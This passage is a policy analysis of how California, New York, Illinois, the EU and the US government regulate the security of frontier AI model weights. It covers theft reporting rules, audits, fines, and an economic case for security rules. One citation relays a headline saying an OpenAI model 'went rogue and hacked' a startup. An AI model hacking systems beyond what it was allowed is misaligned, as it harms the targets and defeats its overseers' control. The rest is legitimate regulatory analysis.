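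SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer decides what security to commit to in its own framework, then must follow it or face civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The developer can weaken those commitments later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could still exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, as it did in 2025, provided it explained why.

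Developers may leave details out of the published framework to protect their cybersecurity. This is sensible, since thieves can read it too, but outsiders may then be unable to tell a strong promise from a weak one.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but copying a model's weights without permission counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A gang could steal the weights of an unreleased model and demand a ransom, and the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule. Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury must be reported within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour deadline doesn't cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, however dangerous the model is, because such a theft is not yet a critical safety incident.

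None of the known cases would have been reportable as a theft of weights. The Discord group used Mythos Preview without taking its weights, and the hacker who got into OpenAI's messages in 2023 took information about its technology. The narrow definition probably spares developers from reporting every employee who opens a file without authorization. But by the time somebody has been hurt, the thief has already had the model for some time, and investigators may never connect the injury with a stolen copy.

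### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, would have required developers to report a theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. The state then amended the act to resemble California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as closely matched in definitions, thresholds and structure, so New York seems to have given up its broader reporting trigger. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

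Illinois took the same approach in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A theft of weights is again reportable only if it leads to death or injury (McDonald Hopkins, *Big tech, meet big oversight*).

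Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with its own framework. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow.

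An audit should catch a developer that promises two-person approval and doesn't enforce it, but not necessarily one that never promised it. If a developer's framework excludes sophisticated insiders, an auditor who checks only compliance with it has no reason to test the defences against them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a developer's practices with industry best practice as well as with its own policies.

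They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower grades, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception. The top two of the four grades are not yet feasible. Even a thorough audit can go out of date within weeks, so a yearly one could miss a new data centre or a change of supplier. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has also called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

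### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

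The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the safety and security chapter of its code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign the code must set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The last category leaves each company to decide whether to expect state hackers, though a leading laboratory could hardly claim not to expect them.

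Signatories also agree to encrypt the weights, keep a register of every place they are stored, harden the interfaces to them and check the backgrounds of people with access. They may use different measures if these achieve the same objectives. A March 2025 draft made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final text dropped the reference to RAND. Anthropic has signed the code, so a regulator could ask whether its standard, which excludes sophisticated insiders, protects well enough against insiders. Under SB 53, the main question would be whether Anthropic had kept to its standard.

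Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was injured. The code gives the copying of weights as an example of such a breach. Signatories must also protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, including while the model is shelved. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from them.

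The Act applies to models that a developer places on the European market, and its recitals exclude some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, so a model that never leaves an American laboratory may fall outside it. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
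|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main security duty | Models above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later | 2 August 2025, fines a year later |
| Standard or description | Description that the developer must follow | Description that the developer must follow | The same, with a yearly audit | General standard, with specific measures in the code |
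| Reporting a theft of weights | 15 days, if it causes death or injury | 72 hours, apparently with the same condition | 72 hours, if it causes death or injury | Five days for signatories of the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 200 times the highest fine in Illinois. The American fines are too small to justify much spending on security by themselves. They may still matter to a company that doesn't want a court to find that it broke its own safety promises.

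All four laws place these duties on the developer. A data supplier like Mercor can hold a laboratory's secrets without having any of these duties, unless the developer passes them on by contract.

### What the US government asks for and offers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary federal reviews of the most powerful models before release and rules out using the reviews to create a licensing system. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, instead describes the order as making the reviews mandatory.

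Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, and the final order gives no criteria for choosing the partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

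The White House nearly signed a similar order in May but called off the ceremony after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. But the government has other ways to apply pressure. In the month Trump signed the later order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A developer might reasonably worry that refusing a voluntary review would have consequences.

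The review does little to prevent theft and could slightly increase the risk. In the earlier example, a full 30-day review would lengthen the 13 weeks before release to about 17, unless the developer shortened another stage. It would also give the government's testers access that somebody could steal. The order makes that access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Outsiders can't check those rules because, as Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports, the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework.

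The order doesn't require developers to protect covered models better than other models. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Many of these organisations have small security teams, so their logins may be easier to steal.

To help companies, the order created a clearinghouse through which they and the government find software flaws and coordinate repairs. In July the government added the Gold Eagle Initiative, which uses frontier AI to share information about threats and how to fix them (National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*). Laboratories benefit from both, much as banks do. Neither is designed to tell a laboratory which foreign agencies are trying to steal its weights, or to help it vet its staff. The government may provide such help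 in secret, but people who know the field still list it among the things laboratories need.

### What it costs to go beyond SL3

Brianna Rosen thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully reached SL3. She told the Financial Times that they would still need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access. Gupta reports that Rosen also warned this could slow the development and improvement of models. In udn's account of the same interview, Rosen also mentions a loss of competitiveness and a real economic cost.

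Stronger security is a burden mainly because it slows daily work, and less because of the equipment it requires. A researcher on an isolated network can't install a new software library from the internet and must wait for somebody to check it. A colleague who used to look at the weights directly must now ask for a new command in the interface. A company that insists on vetted suppliers may wait longer for chips or pay more for them. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at the laboratories are trying to improve protection without slowing development. That aim is reasonable, but it rules out some of the strongest measures.

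Small delays can matter a great deal in this industry. No laboratory has published a measured figure for how much isolation slows research, but suppose it makes research 10 per cent slower. A developer that would otherwise need 26 weeks to build its next model would finish 2.6 weeks late. The top model on Epoch AI's index typically keeps its place for about seven weeks, so the delay would use up more than a third of the time in which the developer could expect to lead.

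The delay would hurt each developer less if its competitors had to accept it too. This is a good argument for a common rule, because a company that wants to be more careful may be afraid to go first. However, the rule would not bind foreign developers, and Trump has already cited competition with China as a reason to avoid one. That objection has some force, but the best open Chinese models are months behind on cyber tasks, so American developers could probably accept a delay of two or three weeks without losing their lead.

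Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could be doing much more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen emphasises help from the government, including classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The two positions are compatible, because a government that required companies to defend against foreign intelligence services would have to tell them something about what those services can do.

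According to Newsit, Anthropic considers protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that requires the public and private sectors to cooperate. Anthropic seems to be inviting the government to share the work, and perhaps the expense. In the replies that Gupta and Newsit report, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responds to Neuberger's call for requirements.

### Would developers spend enough without a rule?

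Economists would call the harm to outsiders an externality, because the developer's decisions about security impose it on other people. A developer pays for all of its security. If a thief takes its model, the developer loses sales and part of its lead, but hospitals, banks and other victims suffer the harm from any attacks that use the model. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

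In this example with invented figures, a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and the chance of a theft this year is 10 per cent. The developer can buy three security improvements, one after another.

| Improvement | Cost | Chance of theft | Expected saving for the developer | Expected saving for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 million | Falls from 10% to 5% | $100 million | $500 million |
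| Second | $100 million | Falls from 5% to 2% | $60 million | $300 million |
| Third | $200 million | Falls from 2% to 1% | $20 million | $100 million |

The developer buys the first improvement and stops, since the second would cost $100 million and save it only $60 million. The second is clearly worth buying for society as a whole. The third costs more than it saves even counting everyone's losses, so the argument doesn't justify unlimited security. A rule requiring every laboratory to meet SL5 immediately could also waste money.

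One objection is that developers already have a strong interest in protecting their weights, which are among their most valuable assets. In the example, the developer would buy the second improvement voluntarily if a theft would cost it more than $3.3 billion ($100 million divided by 0.03). A loss of that size is plausible for a company whose business depends on having the best model.

Developers respond to threats to their business. No law required OpenAI to speed up its security changes, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a report that it did so, with changes that included more vetting of staff, after DeepSeek released a rival model that had allegedly used ChatGPT data.

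But this self-interest is strongest when the thief is a rival. A criminal group that privately runs a stolen model to attack hospitals may take no customers from the developer. The developer could lose little besides its reputation, and would not lose that if nobody traced the attacks to its model. The developer's interest also weakens as a model ages. A shelved model is the clearest case because it earns nothing, yet the danger that led the developer to shelve it remains. A developer might be tempted to cut spending on guarding such a model even though the public would want that spending to rise.

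Companies may also underspend because they don't know how capable their attackers are, and investors can't easily see whether a laboratory is secure. The experts udn cites blame weak protection on financial cost, competition and too little government involvement. Better information would help with the last of these, but it would not make a company pay for harm to strangers.

Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, suggested a liability rule for software in general at an event described in Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026). Companies would be liable for a bad outcome only if they had not taken certain basic precautions. Applied to stolen weights, this rule would give a developer a reason to meet a known standard without making it pay for every theft by a foreign intelligence service.

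The Harvard computer scientist James Mickens pointed out at the same event that AI changes the kinds of attack a company has to expect, so any list of precautions would need regular revision. Courts would also have to establish that a stolen model had contributed to the harm, which would be hard if the thief ran it in private. A rule that applies before any theft avoids this problem. As customers, governments could also ask for better security without waiting for new legislation. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts.

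If a government wants models protected against the best foreign intelligence services, there is a fair case for it to pay part of the cost, since much of the benefit goes to the public. The case is weaker for SL3, which protects against criminals and dishonest employees. That protection is an ordinary cost of holding something valuable, and companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford it.
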